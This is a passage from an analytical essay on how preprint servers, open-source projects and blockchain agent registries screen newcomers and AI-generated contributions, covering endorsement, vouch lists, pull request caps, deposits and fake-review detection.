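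arXiv asks endorsers for a fairly light check. They should either know the person or see the paper, make sure that it suits the subject area, and refuse authors who don't know the basic facts of the field. They do not have to read the paper in detail or establish that it is correct, and moderators can still reject it. PhilSci-Archive, a preprint server for the philosophy of science, now also requires endorsements from most outsiders. It asks even less of endorsers, who need only look at the work briefly and judge it relevant to the profession.

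Relevance is probably the easiest of these tests for a machine-written paper to pass, just as "mrfr" passed the Mastodon server's form. Personal knowledge of the author is harder to fake, but an endorser may choose to rely on the paper instead. Endorsing a person also doesn't cover the tools they use later. An author whom a colleague endorsed in 2015 can have an agent write this year's papers without seeking another endorsement.

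Unlike Lobsters, arXiv keeps endorsements private. Endorsers can also record a refusal, which only the administrators see. arXiv may withdraw an author's endorsement or suspend someone's right to endorse. As its rules describe them, neither penalty extends to others the same endorser let in. Endorsers thus risk little but also gain little, and the easiest response to a stranger's request is to ignore it.

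Some endorsers do much more than arXiv asks. Martin Monperrus, who reports receiving more requests because of generative AI, requires a complete draft of the paper and a LinkedIn profile with a verified identity. He then runs the draft through an automated AI review, and endorses only if the request passes all three steps. This gives strangers a predictable way to get endorsed, but excludes anyone unwilling to verify their identity with a private company.

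### Researchers who know nobody

In an *Open Letter* (April 2026), a disabled independent researcher with no contacts among arXiv's authors objected to the rule. The letter reproduces an exchange with arXiv's support staff from 11 to 16 January. The researcher argued that a neutral-looking requirement disproportionately harms people whose disabilities keep them out of academic networks, and asked for an accommodation. As an alternative to endorsement, the researcher proposed that arXiv hold such papers in a provisional state until its staff had reviewed them.

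arXiv replied that "we cannot make exceptions" and that it keeps no list of potential endorsers beyond what its site provides. According to the letter, it did not respond to the proposal. The researcher considers this a breach of the US law against disability discrimination in federally funded programmes, which applied, on this view, because Cornell University then ran arXiv. That is one party's legal opinion, but the practical complaint is hard to dismiss. arXiv's instructions tell newcomers to look for endorsers among the authors of related papers, and also tell them not to email many at once. Someone without colleagues has to write to strangers a few at a time and hope that one replies.

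The exchange predates the change of 21 January, so the change did not cause this researcher's difficulty. People without an institutional address already needed an endorser. The new rule extends that requirement to newcomers at recognised institutions, who are more likely to have a colleague eligible to endorse them. They now compete with unaffiliated newcomers for the same endorsers' attention.

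In its general guidance, arXiv acknowledges that endorsement may be imperfect and notes that people without one can still publish on their own websites or submit to journals. It argues that endorsement is much cheaper than peer review, which lets the service stay free. The provisional route would return the work of checking to arXiv's staff and volunteers. That work might still be manageable if arXiv limited the route to a fixed number of papers a month, but some papers would then have to wait.

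### Flooding by authors already inside

The stricter rule did not stop the growth in submissions. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, eight months after the change. The September 2026 papers generated almost 9,000 support tickets. These totals do not show that endorsement failed, since they don't separate first-time authors from the rest, and submissions might have grown faster without it. But much of the problem came from repeat submissions, which an entry rule does not limit. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault (2026) that a relatively small share of authors were sending many low-quality papers and taking up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time.

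On 1 October arXiv therefore limited everyone to two submissions per calendar month, with at most three active at once. According to theHigherGeometer's (2026) summary of the rules on Mastodon, the monthly limit covers all subjects and counts rejected papers but not papers that a co-author submits. Ten co-authors who take turns submitting can still post 20 papers a month.

The cap and the endorsement rule depend on each other. Without the cap, one endorsed author could submit any number of papers, and without endorsement, an author who reached the cap could open another account. With both, someone working alone who wants to submit 20 papers a month needs ten accounts, each with its own endorsement.

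The preprint server still received a record 42,152 submissions in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). But October is a day longer than September, and submissions per day rose by only about 1%. One month is too short to judge the cap.

arXiv also punishes authors after entry. In May 2026 Dietterich announced one-year bans for submitting papers with "incontrovertible evidence" of unchecked AI output, such as references to papers that do not exist or a chatbot's leftover remarks to the author. The Next Web reported that a section chair has to confirm each ban, that authors can appeal, and that a banned author's later papers must first pass peer review elsewhere. Sigurðsson described a milder version of that last condition to CERN Courier (2026) in July. It applies in a number of cases, depending on the reason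 for the suspension, and typically ends after three peer-reviewed papers. Anyone who misrepresents their identity or affiliation risks a permanent suspension, under arXiv's rules on *Identity and affiliation*.

Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports that research integrity experts welcomed the bans but doubted that arXiv could enforce them at scale. Under the October cap, a year's ban prevents an author from making at most 24 submissions. If arXiv caught one careless paper in 50, an author would lose an average of about half a submission for each one submitted, plus risk some embarrassment. Authors can also easily remove the evidence that triggers a ban by having a program check that every reference exists.

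The ban applies to the authors, and arXiv normally holds all co-authors responsible for a paper if they agreed to be listed. Their endorsers face no comparable penalty. This protects people who endorse in good faith, whom arXiv must avoid discouraging because every new author needs an endorser. But it also means that someone who endorses everyone who asks has little reason to stop.

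## Vouch lists in open-source projects

arXiv keeps its endorsements private, so an outsider can't see who admitted whom. Vouch, a tool that Mitchell Hashimoto released in February 2026, records a code project's admissions in a text file that anyone can read. Hashimoto, known for the infrastructure tool Terraform, built it for his terminal emulator, Ghostty. In the documentation, a copy of which appears in Ecosyste.ms' *Vouch* (2026), he argues that projects need to state openly whom they trust, now that effort no longer screens out poor contributions.

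### From pull request to decision

The file holds one username per line. A minus sign turns an entry into a denouncement, a recorded statement that the project should keep the account out. A reason may follow, but the format doesn't require one. A short list might look like this:

```
ana
github:ben
-github:mallory Sent forty untested patches
```

Suppose Noor, whom nobody on the project knows, opens a pull request. GitHub runs a program that looks up her username in the project's vouch list and classifies her as vouched, denounced or unknown. Noor is unknown, so the program closes her request if the project has switched on automatic closure. To get in, she has to persuade an insider, for example by explaining in a discussion thread what she wants to change. If the insider replies "vouch", the software adds her name to the list. Noor can then reopen her request, which passes the check and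 waits for review like any other.

By default, the insiders who can vouch for contributors include anyone with GitHub's "triage" role, which lets people sort incoming reports but not change the code. Hashimoto, under the username mitchellh, announced a later release that lets projects name their vouchers in a second file instead. It also lets an organisation share one list across its projects, and it can submit each change to the list as a pull request so that others can review it first.

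Being on the list doesn't let Noor vouch for anyone else. Within one project, one bad admission can't lead to others as it can in an invitation tree, so an attacker who wants ten accounts on the list needs ten decisions by insiders. The list is less useful for holding those insiders responsible, because an entry has no field for the voucher, the date or what the voucher checked. The file's edit history may record some of this, but a program that reads only the current list gets just the name. The name is also a weak identifier, because people can rename their GitHub accounts and somebody else may later claim the old name.

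A project can also reverse the default and admit everyone except denounced accounts. This makes it much easier for newcomers to join, but anyone can evade a denouncement by opening a second account, as people did with HackerOne's reputation penalties. Under the stricter setting, a second account doesn't help because nobody has vouched for it.

### The exemption for bots

Vouch's checks skip accounts that GitHub marks as bots and collaborators who can already change the code. Accounts marked as bots generally belong to registered apps. An agent that works through such an app therefore needs no vouch, but the same agent using an ordinary user account needs one, as a person would.

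The exemption makes sense for routine tools, such as those that propose component updates. A maintainer usually has to install an app before it can act in a project, and installing it is a kind of vouch. But that vouch covers the whole app. If the app runs a general-purpose coding agent, the bot mark doesn't show who asked for a particular change or whether anyone read it before it was submitted.

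GitHub made the opposite choice for its own pull request limits. Requests opened by its Copilot agent or any other AI agent count towards the limit of the user behind them, according to GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*. This is a simple form of operator binding. Vouch could do something similar by looking up the person who started the agent instead of the account that submitted its work.

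A recent change at GitHub could also disable Vouch's check by accident. In the February documentation, Vouch checks pull requests through a trigger called `pull_request_target`, which gives a program access to a project's secrets, such as its passwords for other services. If the program then runs a stranger's code, that code can steal the secrets. GitHub announced in *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (2026) that public projects would have to explicitly allow the trigger from December 2. A project that still relies on the trigger but has not allowed it no longer has a working check, so pull requests from unknown accounts stay open.

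### Ghostty, Tangled and the evidence so far

Vouch had 3,024 stars on GitHub eleven days after Hashimoto created the project. Stars indicate interest more than use, though, and he described the system as experimental. There is little evidence of its effects, even for Ghostty. Judging it would require knowing how many pull requests the check closed, how many of those were good, and how many of the people turned away later asked for a vouch.

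Tangled, a code-hosting service built on the same protocol as Bluesky, introduced its own version of the vouch list in spring 2026. One of its developers reports in a weekly note, oppi.li's *2026-18* (2026), already finding "great value" in using it to identify trustworthy pull requests. This is an early impression from someone who helped build the service, though it is first-hand.

Tangled attaches vouches to people instead of projects. It shows a vouch or denouncement only to the person who made it and to those who have vouched for that person, and neither has an automatic consequence. If Ana has vouched for Ben, and Ben has denounced Mallory, Ana sees Ben's denouncement when Mallory sends her a patch, but she can ignore it.

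When Tangled launched vouching, users could see an opinion of a contributor but not the evidence behind it. A week later, oppi.li's *2026-19* (2026) described a new feature that suggests, when a pull request arrives, that the recipient vouch for or denounce the sender, and attaches the request as evidence. Other users can then read the patch behind a denouncement and decide whether they agree, which a line in Vouch's file seldom allows. Tangled also plans to make vouches count for less as they age.

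Vouch can automatically close a hundred requests from strangers, while Tangled leaves them all in the queue for Ana to review. Tangled attaches advice to some, but many will have none because nobody Ana has vouched for has encountered the sender. Because visibility is restricted, Mallory may never learn of the denouncement and can't answer it.

### When projects share their lists

Vouch lists are separate so far, but the software lets a project read other projects' lists, which would turn them into a web of trust. This would help newcomers to a project. As It's FOSS's *Mitchell Hashimoto Launches 'Vouch' to Fight AI Slop in Open Source Ecosystem* points out, people who have earned trust in one place don't have to earn it again everywhere else.

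Mistakes travel the same way. Suppose a project imports twenty lists. An attacker has tried to get onto all of them, with a 5% chance of success each time. An honest newcomer has contributed to all twenty projects, with a 1% chance each time that somebody wrongly denounces them. The importing project can act on a single list or wait until several agree:

| Lists that must agree | Chance the attacker gets in | Chance the honest newcomer is shut out |
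|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 18% |
| 2 | 26% | 2% |
| 3 | 8% | 0.1% |

The documentation describes sharing as in the top row, where trust in one project carries over to the next. Requiring agreement among projects helps a great deal, but only if the twenty projects decide independently, and the same is true of PGP's three introducers. Once projects import from one another, three matching entries may all come from one hurried decision, and the file format gives an importer no reliable way to tell.

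Projects also vouch for different purposes. A maintainer of a small theme collection may reasonably vouch for anyone who seems polite, because a bad theme does little harm. If a cryptography library imports that list, an attacker can get vouched for at the theme collection and then use that vouch at the library. The library's vouching is then only as strict as that of the least strict project whose list it imports.

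Denouncements can be unfair. One example in the documentation lists the reason as "Submitted AI slop", meaning low-quality material that people generate in bulk. A maintainer could write that line about a student who sent one careless patch. Another project could then import the entry and, two years later, close the student's next patch, although nobody there has seen the first one. The entry doesn't expire, and the student has no obvious person to appeal to except the maintainer who wrote it. If that maintainer withdraws it, projects that reread the list will pick up the correction, but anyone who has copied the names will not. In *Show HN*, rosslazer has already announced an index that collects Vouch files and computes a reputation score for each user.

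Critics of Vouch have compared such scoring to a social credit system. Hashimoto responds to such objections by saying that the tool imposes no policy, and that each project decides whom to vouch for, how, and with what consequences. He also maintains that open source has always worked on trust, and that every project already has a group of people it trusts, whether or not it lists them.

This is a good answer for a single project, which was always free to ignore anyone, but it is less convincing for shared lists. When forty projects import one denouncement, each has made a defensible choice about whom to admit, but nobody has considered whether the person deserved exclusion from all forty. A public entry also harms its subject in a way that an unanswered patch does not. Projects could avoid most of these problems by importing only vouches, or by treating an outside denouncement as a reason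 to look more closely, as Tangled does.

### What maintainers object to

A vouch list screens senders before anyone sees their work. Whether that is sensible depends partly on why maintainers reject machine-made contributions. Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose counted the reasons in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (November 2026). They searched 10,000 popular and mature GitHub projects for pull requests with "slop" or a similar term in the title or label. After removing false matches by hand, they had 1,786, the earliest from July 2024. There were at most five a month for the first year or so, and more than 320 in each of May, June and July 2026.

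These requests came from only 76 of the 10,000 projects. Half of the 76 had fewer than five, while two projects accounted for about 42% of the total. Hugging Face's Transformers, a machine-learning library, had 454, and Click, a Python package, had 291. The count is a lower bound, since many maintainers close such requests without using the word. Even so, it suggests that a few projects receive a large share of these requests and that most have little need to restrict who can contribute.

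Maintainers closed nearly all of the requests without merging them, typically within about six hours. A study from before AI coding tools found that projects merged about 85% of pull requests. This difference is weak evidence about AI-written code in general, because maintainers had chosen these requests for their faults, and a good AI-written contribution would rarely get the label. The rejected requests were ordinary in size, with a median of one commit and two changed files in both studies, so a filter for unusually large changes would miss most of them.

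Raskin and colleagues then read the discussions and sorted the reasons people gave. Adding up their categories for human maintainers gives 1,161 stated reasons, some of them attached to the same request:

| What the reason concerned | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The change itself: broken, untested, duplicate, pointless and so on | 691 | 60% |
| A breach of the project's rules, including its AI policy | 242 | 21% |
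| It looked AI-generated, or the maintainer opposed AI contributions | 126 | 11% |
| The contributor: a suspicious profile, or no reply to questions | 102 | 9% |

Maintainers gave no reason in a further 439 cases, about a quarter of the requests examined, although the paper's abstract describes this as most of them. Three quarters of the 439 came from Transformers and Click.

When maintainers give reasons, they mostly object to the work itself. A machine can easily check some of these objections, such as those to the 42 changes that failed to build and the 67 that lacked adequate evidence of testing. A project could return those changes automatically to anyone, vouched for or not, as curl does with code that fails its tests. Other objections require someone who knows the project, such as those to the 92 changes that maintainers found pointless and the 122 that made no sense to them. A vouch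 list saves maintainers from reading such changes, but it relies on guesses based on the sender's history, which a stranger doesn't have.

In 117 of the 126 cases in the third row, the maintainers' only reason was that the request looked AI-generated. This should worry anyone who plans to turn rejections into denouncements. Contributors protested in 4.1% of all cases, which Raskin and colleagues take as partial reassurance that the maintainers were usually right. The reassurance is weak, because a newcomer falsely accused on a first attempt may leave without protesting. Only 14% of contributors had disclosed their use of AI at the outset, and fewer will do so if disclosure leads to a label and then to an entry in a shared file.

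### Limits on quantity

GitHub's own tools mostly don't assess who is sending a pull request. Since June 2026, projects have been able to cap the number of pull requests that any user without write access can have open at once, and in August GitHub extended the setting to whole organisations (*Set pull request limits at the organization level*, 2026). Maintainers can exempt individual users they trust. Draft pull requests don't count towards the cap, so a contributor can prepare several changes and choose which to submit.

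GitHub quotes maintainers who like its cap on open pull requests per user. Nicholas Tindle of AutoGPT, an agent project, says the cap has made the team want to review pull requests again, because no single person can have five or ten bad ones waiting. In *GitHub supports limiting open PRs per user*, posted to the mailing list of the mapping program GRASS, Karlovská (2026) suggested trying a cap of two or three, in the hope that people would choose their best work.

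The figures from Raskin and colleagues suggest that a cap would do much less where the problem is worst. Click's 291 flagged requests came from 256 accounts, and the 454 at Transformers came from 298. If each account could have sent only one request ever, Click would still have received 256, a reduction of 12%, and Transformers 298, a reduction of 34%. A real cap is looser, because an account can open another request once one is closed, and these projects close them within hours. Caps help against a few prolific contributors but not much against hundreds of accounts that each try once, whether those belong to hundreds of people or to a handful of operators.

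GitHub acknowledges that a limit in one project has no effect on somebody who sends patches to hundreds of projects. In June, the company was still exploring ways to detect such activity.

Chiang reports that GitHub added automatic exemptions on 28 October. A project can let users exceed the cap if their accounts are old enough or if it has already merged a set number of their pull requests. With these exemptions, the limit again depends on who sends the pull request. Merged work is the better criterion because it shows that somebody in the project found a contribution useful, although an agent could build such a record by correcting typos. Account age shows only that the account has existed for a while. An operator can register fifty accounts today for free and wait, while a capable programmer who joined GitHub last week remains subject to the cap.

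The table compares how these rules affect a stranger with one patch and an operator with fifty new accounts, assuming the project doesn't discover that the accounts are connected. It includes Godot's rule, which the next part explains.

| Rule | A stranger's first patch | Fifty accounts with one operator |
|---|---|---|
| Vouch required | Closed until an insider vouches | Fifty vouches needed |
| Only denounced accounts blocked | Goes to review | No limit until someone denounces them |
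| Two open requests per user | Goes to review | Up to 100 open at once |
| Godot's rule for newcomers | Goes to review if it is a small fix | Small fixes from all fifty |
| Collaborators only | Not possible | Nothing gets in |

### Closing the door

GitHub has offered the option in the last row since February, when it began letting projects restrict pull requests to collaborators or turn them off (*New repository settings for configuring pull request access*, 2026). In June it extended the restriction to issues, where people report faults and ask for features (GitHub, 2026). Chiang considers this the more serious step because issues are the main way for people who don't write code to take part.

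A project loses less by refusing outside code than it used to. If a maintainer's own agent can produce a fix from a clear description of the fault, a stranger's patch may save little work, and the maintainer at least knows which instructions the agent received. The stranger's description of the fault is still valuable, since an agent can't observe how the program fails on somebody else's machine. A project that runs its own agents therefore has good reason to stop accepting outside pull requests but keep accepting issues. Chiang similarly concludes that outsiders should do more of the reviewing, write tests that reproduce faults, describe problems clearly, and get credit for this work.

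The number of small projects that have shut out outsiders or AI-written code is unknown. The tracker that counted 24 bans among 221 projects lists only projects that have at least 5,000 GitHub stars or are important infrastructure.

Godot, the game engine that refused de Icaza's fix, is one of the stricter projects and has explained its reasons in unusual detail. The Godot Foundation's *Changes to our Contribution Policies* (2026), published on 30 June, barred contributors with three or fewer merged pull requests from proposing new features or large reworkings without permission. They can start with bug fixes and documentation. Godot already banned autonomous agents automatically, and it announced that people would have to write all substantial code themselves.

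The Godot Foundation wants to judge the sender because its reviewers read newcomers' patches partly to teach. They put up with the tedium because a newcomer may become a maintainer. Feedback given to a machine doesn't train a future maintainer. The foundation adds that language models can't learn from specific feedback. This is too strong for agents that keep notes between tasks, since an operator can have an agent record each correction and apply it next time. But the notes belong to the operator, who may take them elsewhere, and Godot would still be short of reviewers.

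A project that hopes to train newcomers as maintainers has a reason to prefer a mediocre human patch to a good one from an agent, even though a test of the work alone would favor the agent's. It also has a reason to be careful with entry requirements, because they affect those same newcomers. Suppose 200 people a year send a project their first patch, ten of them stay, and one eventually becomes a maintainer. If a vouch requirement puts off half of the 200, and those who leave are no less likely to become maintainers than those who persist, the project gains a maintainer every two years instead of every year. It may not notice this loss for several years, although it will see a shorter review queue within a week.

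Even without formal gates, newcomers were finding it harder to get patches merged. Raskin and colleagues cite a study of 294 projects by Afroz and colleagues, which found that merge rates fell in 2025 as the number of pull requests rose, and fell further for one-time contributors than for others. Some of those contributors probably sent slop, but others may have sent sound patches to maintainers who had stopped giving strangers the benefit of the doubt. For them, a clear rule about how to get a vouch could be better than getting no reply, provided somebody answers the request. Vouch has newcomers introduce themselves before they submit a patch. An introduction is quicker to read than a patch, but an agent can write one as easily as it writes code.

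## Stakes, deposits and open registries of agents

An agent can write a convincing introduction at almost no cost, so some designs require a stake instead. A stake is a sum of money that a voucher deposits before the newcomer enters. The voucher forfeits it if somebody proves that the newcomer misbehaved, and otherwise gets it back after an agreed period.

Unlike a ban, a deposit can cost the voucher more than an account is worth.

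### How large a stake has to be

Suppose one operator controls both the voucher and the newcomer, and plans to abuse the newcomer's access. The misconduct yields *G* if nobody detects it. With probability *d* the community does detect it, and the operator then gains nothing and forfeits the stake *S*. On average the operator ends up with

(1 − *d*) × *G* − *d* × *S*

and the plan loses money if

*S* > *G* × (1 − *d*)/*d*.

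If *G* is $10,000 and the community detects one offence in five, the stake has to exceed $40,000.

Detection may also come too late to cancel the gain. A thief who has already moved stolen cryptocurrency keeps it, whatever the project finds out afterwards. The operator then receives *G* in every case, and the stake has to exceed *G*/*d*. For a gain of $10,000:

| Chance of detection | Stake if detection cancels the gain | Stake if the operator keeps the gain |
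|---|---|---|
| 90% | $1,111 | $11,111 |
| 50% | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| 20% | $40,000 | $50,000 |
| 5% | $190,000 | $200,000 |

A community that is poor at detecting misconduct therefore needs very large deposits, and a community that is good at it hardly needs them.

One deposit also can't cover several newcomers. Suppose the operator vouches for ten agents on a single $40,000 stake, and all ten misbehave. On average, eight go undetected and bring in $80,000. The community has an 89% chance of catching at least one, so the operator expects to forfeit about $35,700, for a net gain of about $44,300. AgentValve avoids this problem by reserving trust for one payment at a time.

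If the voucher and the newcomer are different people, the stake doesn't deter the newcomer, because the voucher loses it while the newcomer keeps the proceeds of any abuse. The stake only gives the voucher a reason to check the newcomer carefully or demand a deposit from them.

### Volunteers, wealth and judges

If an honest maintainer stakes $40,000 to vouch for a stranger and puts the risk of misconduct at 1%, a 20% chance of detection makes the expected forfeit only $80. Locking up the money costs more, at $2,000 a year with 5% interest. The deposit may have to stay locked for a long time, since the xz attacker spent two years becoming a maintainer. Few volunteers have $40,000 to spare, and volunteers gain nothing by vouching.

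A company that sells agents can easily afford a stake and treat it as a business expense, so requiring stakes shifts control over admission from the people who know the newcomers to those with capital. Weighting each endorsement by the size of its stake increases this shift. One speculator who deposits $100,000 counts for as much as a hundred maintainers who deposit $1,000 each, although the speculator may never have read the newcomer's code. The size of a deposit reflects both the voucher's confidence and the voucher's wealth, and outsiders can't separate the two. Equal deposits with one vote per member would avoid the weighting but still exclude members who can't afford the deposit.

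Somebody also has to decide what counts as an offence. A deliberate backdoor can look like an honest mistake, and a volunteer project has no court. If the maintainers judge the case and the project keeps the money, they have a financial reason to convict. They could destroy forfeited deposits or give them away, but honest vouchers would still lose money when judges made mistakes. If judges wrongly convict one honest newcomer in a hundred, an honest voucher with a $40,000 stake loses an average of $400 per vouch, five times the expected loss from real misconduct. Maintainers closed 117 pull requests only because the work looked AI-generated, which suggests that they do reject work on thin evidence.

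In *AgentReputation*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) propose basing an agent's deposit on the evidence about it. In their example, a client needs a security audit of software that handles $10 million. One agent has completed 500 debugging tasks with a 92% success rate, but its ten security tasks passed only automated scans. Another has completed 30 security audits with an 85% success rate, checked by human experts. The system ignores the debugging record, prefers the second agent at a standard deposit, and either refuses the first or requires a larger deposit from it.

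This makes sense as a way to price uncertainty, and it puts the stake on the party doing the work. But nobody has tested the proposal, and it gives no rule for calculating the stake. Chishti and colleagues also acknowledge that agents could collude with the verifiers who check them, and suggest assigning verifiers at random. Without a protection like this, *d* falls towards zero and no affordable stake is large enough.

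### Token-curated registries and Proof of Humanity

Blockchain developers had tried to solve the problem of judging applicants years before AI agents needed admission. In 2017 Mike Goldin, then at the blockchain company ConsenSys, described token-curated registries, lists that the holders of a dedicated token maintain by voting. An applicant deposits tokens to propose an entry. If nobody objects within a set period, the entry joins the list. Anyone who objects deposits a matching amount, and the token holders vote, with one vote per token. The winner and those who voted for the winner share the loser's deposit.

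The theory was that a good list attracts applicants, who have to buy tokens, so holders profit from keeping the list good. But a holder who casts more than half of the tokens in a vote can admit anything. The reward also goes to voters who side with the majority, so a voter who wants it has reason to predict how the others will vote. This often leads to the same vote as judging whether the entry is sound, but where the truth is obscure and the popular guess is wrong, an expert does better by voting for that guess.

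Proof of Humanity, a registry of people that opened in 2021, combines deposits with vouching. An applicant submits a video and a deposit, and needs somebody already registered to vouch for them. Anyone can challenge the application during a waiting period, for instance because the same person has registered before. Jurors from Kleros, an online arbitration service, decide the case, and a successful challenger takes the applicant's deposit. If the jurors find that the applicant is a duplicate or doesn't exist, the person who vouched is also removed from the registry.

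Here the newcomer pays the deposit, and the member who vouches risks only their membership. This suits volunteers, who can vouch without any capital, and strangers have a reason to look for fakes because they could win a deposit. But Kleros has a milder form of token voting's weakness, since it draws jurors at random, with better odds for those who have staked more tokens, and pays jurors who agree with the majority.

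The registry's jurors decide a fairly narrow question, whether an applicant is a real person who hasn't registered before. To punish sabotage, a code project would need jurors to judge intent.

### What tea's rewards attracted

If vouching costs volunteers money, compensating them is risky, as the tea protocol shows. This blockchain system, meant to reward open-source developers, paid out tokens based on measurements of software packages, including how packages depended on one another. A dependency resembles a vouch because a programmer who builds on a package has chosen to rely on it.

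People soon began publishing spam packages. DevClass' *Npm overflowing with Tea spam* reports that npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages, received more than 890,000 new packages over six months. The security company Phylum estimated that between 613,000 and 667,000 of them, around 70%, were tea spam.

AWS's *Amazon Inspector detects over 150,000 malicious packages linked to token farming campaign* shows that the problem persisted. It describes a search that began with a new detection rule on 24 October 2025 and ended on 12 November. The packages had little or no original code, and automated tools had published them through many developer accounts. Groups of packages depended on one another in circles, much as fake members vouch for one another. Files named tea.yaml linked the packages to cryptocurrency wallets. AWS has a commercial interest in the finding because it sells the scanner,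 but the wallet files are good evidence that the motive was to earn tokens.

"Malicious" needs some qualification, because AWS found no overtly harmful code in the packages. They harmed the registry, which had to store them, and programmers looking for real software.

Tea rewarded publishers without requiring them to put up anything they could lose. With no stake, the deterrence condition fails for any positive gain unless detection is certain. Publishing on npm is free, so even a tiny expected reward made another package worth publishing.

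### ERC-8004 without a deposit

ERC-8004, a registry standard for agents, went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026. There is no payment for feedback, and the only charge is the blockchain's transaction fee. The standard has three registries. The identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file describing it. The reputation registry stores feedback from clients, the people or programs that have supposedly used the agent. The validation registry is meant to record independent checks of an agent's work, including checks by parties who have staked money on getting them right.

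The first draft of *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) required an agent to authorise a client before the client could rate it, which the agent would do on accepting a task. A later draft, Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, kept this rule as a signed permission but acknowledged that Sybil attacks remained possible. The live version dropped the rule, so anyone except an agent's registered owner and the owner's authorised accounts can now rate the agent. An owner can get around this exception by using a new wallet.

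Requiring an agent's permission to rate it would have stopped strangers from attacking its score. But an operator could still have authorised a thousand fake clients, and a dishonest agent could have withheld permission from customers likely to complain.

Ethereum's draft standard leaves forfeiture and other penalties for bad validators to separate validation protocols. Bryan made a similar choice in ERC-8107, which builds on ERC-8001. ERC-8001 leaves both reputation and deposits to add-on modules, and Bryan supplied a module for trust without deposits.

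Xiong, Li and colleagues studied how the open registries worked in practice by collecting every identity and feedback record on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. Their paper, *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, leaves out the validation registry, the part of the design with a place for stakes, because it was not yet running on any of the three during that period.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
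|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Median cost of one feedback record | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Feedback from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
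| Rated agents with no feedback left after its removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

The percentages in the second row amount to about 12,000 of the 173,473 agents, or 7%. These are agents whose files merely list a service address, so the number doing useful work is probably smaller. On Ethereum, 53% of entries had no link to a file, and 446 bulk transactions had created almost half of them. A total of 49,187 agents, nearly all on BNB Smart Chain, shared the same one-sentence description of an AI trading agent.

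Some registrations have no working agent for a harmless reason, such as an operator reserving a name before the agent is ready. Platforms also register agents in bulk for their users, which makes ownership look more concentrated than it is. For example, an account linked to the platform Nookplot received 6,975 identities on Base and passed 6,909 of them on to separate addresses. Even so, the number of registrations overstates the number of working agents by a factor of about 14.

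### One rating for a quarter of a cent

The registry can return the plain average of an agent's ratings, and it accepts almost any number as a rating. If an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, one more rating of

(*n* + 1) × *t* − *n* × *m*

moves the average to any target *t*. The most-rated agent in the data had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9. A single rating of about −155,000 would bring it down to zero.

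Capping ratings at 100 would prevent that trick. An attacker could still add several ratings of 100, but would need more of them for an agent with more honest ratings. Most agents have so few ratings that this requirement is only a small obstacle. Xiong and colleagues calculate that, even with the cap, the median agent on each chain needs only one extra rating of 100 to reach an average of 90.

That costs $0.0027 on Base. Among agents there that had received payments traceable to them, the median total received was $0.70, or 259 times as much. The payments an agent has received are only a rough guide to what an attacker could steal, but the gap is large enough to allow for considerable error.

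Reviewers also use the same rating field for scores out of 5, scores out of 100, yes-or-no answers and revenue in dollars, so an unfiltered average would mix them. Of 764 values above 100 on Base, 730 were revenue figures.

If the averages still reflected quality, an agent registered on two chains should tend to do well or badly on both. Among 159 agents rated on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, there was practically no rank correlation (0.05). Nearly all scored between 90 and 100 on BNB Smart Chain, which left little variation to correlate. Scores that close together also don't help anyone choose between agents.

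Few ratings came with evidence of a transaction. Depending on the chain, between 98.7% and 100% of the records had neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever sent the kind of payment that agents normally use. Some reviewers may have used a free service or paid another way, but it is unlikely that most did.

### How reviewers were flagged

A new wallet usually needs a little of the blockchain's own currency to pay the transaction fee before it can submit feedback. Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer's wallet to the address that first funded it, then to the address that first funded that one, and so on. They treated reviewers whose funding led back to the same source as one coordinated group, and linked groups on different chains if the same address had funded both.

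The method can flag innocent people. Many users get their first currency by withdrawing it from an exchange, and an exchange may pay thousands of customers from one wallet. If a hundred strangers withdrew money from the same wallet and each reviewed an agent, the test would put them in one group. Xiong et al. excluded funding by smart contracts (programs on the blockchain) but describe no similar exclusion for exchange wallets. They also do not report testing the method on reviewers whose owners were known.

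The main test can also miss coordinated reviewers. On Base, one operator funded 80 wallets through a smart contract, so the test did not cover the link between them. Their behaviour revealed the coordination, as each wallet gave ten agents a score of 100 and 79 of the 80 never made another transaction.

The payment records raise a doubt about the flagging method. On Base, 770 feedback records claimed a proof of payment, and 713 of these came from flagged reviewers. The study concludes that such claims are weak evidence that feedback is genuine, since the registry doesn't verify them. But 669 of the 770 records cite real payments, so at least 612 of those from flagged reviewers must do so. Coordinated reviewers may have made purchases to look authentic, or copied details of other people's payments. The method may also have flagged real customers whose money came from a common source.

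This matters more on some chains than on others. On BNB Smart Chain, a single source had funded 20 reviewers who wrote 21,863 records, about 74% of all the feedback there. They gave a score of 70 in 73% of cases and submitted 6,295 records in their busiest 24 hours. Use of the same exchange would not explain this behavior. Ethereum's figure deserves more caution because its reviewers wrote about five records each, which is closer to how ordinary customers behave, and the flagged 73.5% wrote less than half of the feedback.

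Coordinated reviews aren't always fraudulent. A monitoring service might truthfully rate thousands of agents from several wallets, although a registry that counts those wallets separately would still overstate how many independent opinions it holds. Flagged reviews also didn't consistently favor the agents. Where unflagged ratings remained for comparison, flagged ones raised the median score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain.

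### Growth up to September

Later counts differ, but they show rapid growth. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used totals from a public registry service. The updated survey *Web3 × AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used blockchain records.

| Data up to | Study | Blockchains | Registered agents | Feedback records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 May 2026 | Xiong and colleagues | 3 | 173,473 | 155,300 |
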